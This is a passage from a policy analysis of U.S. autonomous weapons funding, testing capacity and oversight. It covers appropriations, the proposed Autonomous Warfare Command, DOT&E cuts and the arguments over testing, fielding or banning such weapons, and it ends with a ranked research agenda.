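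The committees left out the $53.6 billion mainly because they objected to the method of funding, not because they wanted more caution about autonomous weapons. House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated" to pay for major purchases this way, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators complained that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. They also pointed out that programmes funded this way get no extension when Congress misses its deadline and temporarily continues the previous year's funding.

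The argument for steady funding applies at least as strongly to safety research. One-off funding can pay for a test range, but testers need years to learn how weapons fail, and datasets need new images every time an enemy changes its camouflage. A laboratory without a reliable budget will also struggle to keep the people who understand its results.

Comparing SABER's $12.6 million in contracts with the $54.6 billion request is not a fair measure of the Pentagon's priorities, because the contracts run over more than one year and the weapon programmes do tests of their own. With that caveat, the request comes to about $4,300 for weapons for every dollar in SABER contracts to attack them in tests, or about $79 if only the $1.0 billion in the regular request is counted.

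If each live test flight of a small drone cost $5,000, the 2,995 error-free flights needed to claim fewer than 1 wrong attack in 1,000 would cost about $15 million. The 29,956 needed to claim fewer than 1 in 10,000 would cost about $150 million. The larger test would add about $15,000 to the price of each drone if the Pentagon bought 10,000 of them, and about $500 if it bought 300,000.

The cost of proving a failure rate depends on the rate and hardly at all on how many drones are bought. Testing therefore takes a smaller share of the budget as purchases grow, while the harm from a shared fault increases. Testing costs even less if several drones use the same recogniser and testers can reuse some results, although they would still need to check each drone's camera and flight path separately.

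### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, issued its timetable two months later. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the team plans to consult Congress on the command's proposed powers by the end of December, send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027.

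A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would allow one, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The team's memorandum says that without a new law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which suggests the Pentagon would go ahead with a weaker version.

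The approved mission is partly to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Reliability and civilian harm don't appear in the parts Vincent quotes. The command won't necessarily neglect them, since the Pentagon's existing rules on testing and approval would still apply to its weapons.

A single command could fix some of the problems that scattered programmes create. It could pay to test different services' weapons together, run one system for reporting errors and keep a shared library of images. The memorandum also told the team to give the services direction on new career fields for robotics by 4 December. Operators who spent a whole career with these weapons might learn their weaknesses better than Patriot crews did from rote drills.

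Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could let it shape purchases as well as use the weapons. That could create a conflict of interest, because its leaders would have a strong reason to read ambiguous test results favourably. Someone outside the command would need to check those results.

The timetable also leaves little room for trials. The memorandum came about ten months before 1 October 2027. At 20 trials a day, testers could complete about 6,100 in that time, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 for two weapon designs if neither made a mistake. Any substantial retraining of a recogniser would use up some of those trials.

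### Fewer people to check the results

The obvious outside check is DOT&E. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year and said an internal review had found redundant work.

Halving DOT&E's staff is partly defensible because it need not reduce the number of operational trials, most of which the armed services conduct. DOT&E approves the plans, observes the trials and writes an independent assessment. But that assessment is most useful where a service wants its new weapon to pass, and errors by a learned recogniser are hard to find in a contractor's summary. The remaining staff have to cover ships, aircraft, missiles and a fast-growing number of autonomous weapons, so they will presumably have to examine some of them less closely.

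The responsible-AI division, part of the Pentagon's AI office, is much smaller. Its job includes helping the department assess, test and monitor AI. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the division's seven vacancies while the AI office was being reorganised. The AI office had reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. If each post costs $250,000 a year, filling all seven would cost $1.75 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the smallest DAWG figure before Congress.

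The division also runs a council where the services compare problems. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that officials from four parts of the Pentagon said more collaboration might have eased difficulties they faced during that time. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished.

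GAO's survey is the closest public view of what this means in practice. Ten Pentagon organisations each answered questions about one AI project between June and August 2025. Six had identified risks in operational use and four had not, according to EconoTimes. The four are arguably more worrying, because almost any tool that picks out targets or processes surveillance could fail in the field. An office that has found no risks may not have looked very hard, or its project may still have been at an early stage when it answered.

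Respondents for seven of the ten projects in GAO's survey expected continuous monitoring after deployment, and the other three didn't know. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI principles, but nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. GAO cautioned that the answers from ten projects can't be generalized to the whole department. The survey also didn't measure how often the systems make mistakes.

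The Pentagon has also changed what it means by "responsible AI." According to GAO, its January 2026 AI strategy tied the term to models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military operations. A division could follow that instruction without learning whether a model mistakes ambulances for targets.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. But an earlier GAO recommendation, to set a timetable for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025. The Pentagon had said it needed more money to carry it out fully.

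### What pending laws would add

Congress is considering several measures that would produce better evidence. One, in the House Armed Services Committee's bill, would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk. To be useful for weapon safety, the programme's reports would need to record what the operator meant to attack. Otherwise, a drone hitting the wrong truck could be classed as the same kind of incident as a chatbot leaking a document.

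The same bill would speed up the approval and deployment of new AI models on the department's shared platforms. The Senate committee's version would require target-selection records and a repository of failures, and the Coons-Reed bill would limit each weapon's approval to three years. Another Senate provision would restrict DAWG's funds and the defence secretary's travel money until the Pentagon delivers reports that Congress has already ordered.

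By early September Congress had not enacted either chamber's defence policy bill. Even an enacted bill might create duties without funding them, because Congress normally appropriates money in a separate law. If a reporting programme had no money for analysts, nobody would study the incidents it collected.

Military Times reported that Senators Reed, Coons and Mark Warner wrote to the administration on 21 September that they feared agencies had put rapid adoption ahead of "effective governance". People who agree that wrong engagements are terrible can still disagree about how to balance speed and assurance.

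### Test first, field sooner or prohibit

People who want assurance before fielding can point out that a fault is much cheaper to fix in one prototype than in 10,000 drones that share it. A weapon that kills friendly troops also quickly becomes less useful. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby, which made them slower to respond to real missiles. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". On this view, testing gives commanders a reason to use the weapon.

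Their opponents reply that people die while engineers test. Hegseth put this in terms of national security in January 2026, when he said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ. A similar argument is unusually strong for counter-drone weapons, because enemy drones are already attacking bases, the defending weapon is often aimed at a machine, and a commander who waits for a better weapon may lose soldiers. In his September memorandum on these weapons, Hegseth accordingly tells commanders to count delay as a risk and allows interim approvals.

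Which side is right depends on whether further testing would prevent more deaths than the delay would cause. Suppose a counter-drone gun would save one life a month, so another six months of testing would mean six more deaths. The gun will fire at 500 targets during its service, and each wrong engagement kills one person. If the extra tests would reduce wrong engagements from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, they would prevent nine deaths, and the delay is worth it. If the rate is already 1 in 200, reaching 1 in 500 would prevent only one or two deaths, and the gun should go into service now.

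Officials can't know which case they are in without some testing. The people at risk may also differ, because delay endangers soldiers on the base while a wrong shot may kill the crew of a passing civilian aircraft. A restricted early version is often the best answer. Soldiers could use the gun while the trials continued, with a human approving every shot and the airspace closed to other aircraft.

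The case for speed is weaker for drones that seek out and attack vehicles or people far from any base, since nobody's immediate defence depends on them. It also doesn't support cutting staff, because seven more people in the responsible-AI division, or more testers at DOT&E, could finish the same trials and reviews sooner.

Supporters of a ban object to both positions. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. Supporters argue that the law of war requires judgements that better recognition can't supply. An attacker has to decide whether a person is surrendering and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, which no sensor measures. If a weapon can't be used lawfully without those judgements,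 reducing its error rate doesn't make its use lawful.

They also worry that safety research makes such weapons seem acceptable. A low error rate on a test range could become an argument for using a weapon in a city, where that rate is a poor guide to how often it would make mistakes.

Cluster munitions offer some support for this fear. Before the 2008 treaty that banned most of them, some governments wanted an exemption for bomblets with self-destruct devices, and the M85's low expected failure rate helped their case. Researchers then counted unexploded M85s in Lebanon and found that they had failed more often than expected. The treaty's negotiators rejected a general exemption for self-destruct devices, but they exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single target and the weapon meets several other conditions.

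That history only partly supports the ban's advocates. Reliability figures made the M85 seem respectable, but independent research on how it performed in war discredited it and helped bring about the prohibition. Such research could also help bring about a ban on autonomous weapons.

A ban on machines that target people would leave a great deal of research to do. Ships would still need automatic guns, drones would still attack tanks, and software would sometimes give operators the wrong label for a target. States that didn't join the treaty could keep the banned weapons, as the United States, Russia and China kept cluster munitions. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a software update can let a drone attack without an operator's approval, and an inspector couldn't see the change from outside.

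The argument for prohibition is most persuasive for autonomous weapons that select people, because recognition is hardest there, and much less persuasive for a gun that fires only at incoming missiles. Research funders should consider the disagreement over prohibition when choosing projects. Research that measures errors is useful whether a government tests a weapon longer, fields it sooner or bans it, but work on telling soldiers from civilians could be wasted if the weapon is banned, or could help someone evade the ban.

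### A ranked research portfolio

Published recommendations cover most of what the research would need to do, but they seldom compare different kinds of work. The order below is a judgement that gives priority to work on failures that have already killed people, then to work that would be useful under any of the three policies, and then to work that costs less.

| Work, in order of priority | Who has called for it or begun it | Failure causes it addresses | Evidence for its rank |
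|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent trials of the whole system, counting attacks on the wrong target | Khlaaf, Cummings | Human error, poor interfaces, degraded communications, malfunctions | All three documented shootdowns involved failures outside target recognition |
| 2. Reports of errors and near misses, with a count of correct engagements | House and Senate committee bills | All causes, especially unanticipated situations | The error rates of learned recognisers in combat are largely unknown |
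| 3. Better displays, and training with wrong advice | Crowe on displays, Hawley on training | Human error and faulty operator-machine interaction | A factor in all three shootdowns, with support from experiments |
| 4. Trials with decoys, jamming and false positions | DARPA, CNAS | Enemy countermeasures | Common in Ukraine, though no confirmed case there involved a learned recogniser |
| 5. Military images from more places and seasons, with local calibration | Liezenga and colleagues, on military training data | Unanticipated situations and recognition errors | Large losses of accuracy in tests, but no confirmed public case in combat |
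| 6. Separate limits on place, time and target | Directive 3000.09 | Malfunctions, coding errors and lost links | Automatic ground avoidance has saved pilots, but no monitor can identify civilians |
| 7. Tests of language models and agents that propose targets | Richard and colleagues | Human error, coding errors and manipulated inputs | Serious errors in simulations, with few validated test methods |

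Whole-system trials come first, although they are the most expensive, because they can reveal several causes at once, including ones nobody had thought to study. Reporting is cheaper but comes second because information alone doesn't fix problems. The Army had seen Patriot's identification problems in exercises and tests before 2003 and still sent it to war with those problems.

Displays and training rank above recognition for a similar reason. Developers can redesign an operator's screen without waiting for a breakthrough in machine learning, and a better screen would also help with conventional software. But the evidence is weaker than the ranking may suggest. Most of the experiments had civilians or cadets do simple tasks, so some of the money should go to trials with experienced crews.

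Recognition ranks fifth partly because weapon programmes already have good commercial and military reasons to fund it. On technical importance alone it would rank higher, because a better recogniser leaves the operator fewer errors to correct, and the laboratory evidence that recognisers lose accuracy is stronger than the evidence for many other items. Weapon programmes have less reason to publish the conditions in which recognition fails, so public money should go first to shared test images and calibration.

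The costs of a few items can be roughly estimated. Gathering and labelling the images for the Chinese radar project described earlier took about 112 months of work, which at $15,000 a month comes to about $1.7 million, excluding aircraft and sensors. Filling the responsible-AI vacancies would cost $1.75 million, another set of contracts like SABER's would cost $12.6 million, and 2,995 drone flights would cost $15 million. The total is about $31 million for one type of drone, or 3 per cent of the $1.0 billion in the regular DAWG request. This estimate leaves out failed trials, repeat trials after retraining, and the flights needed to support the stricter claim of 1 in 10,000, which would cost ten times as much as the 2,995 flights.

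The list leaves out some popular research, such as mathematical proofs that tiny changes to an image won't change how a model classifies it, and training that makes public chatbots refuse military requests. Both are useful, but neither would prevent many attacks on the wrong targets.

New evidence should change the order of funding priorities. If an inquiry found that a language model had proposed the school in Minab as a target, testing such models would belong near the top. If the inquiry traced the error only to an old database entry, the money would do more good in checking target records against current maps and images, with or without AI.
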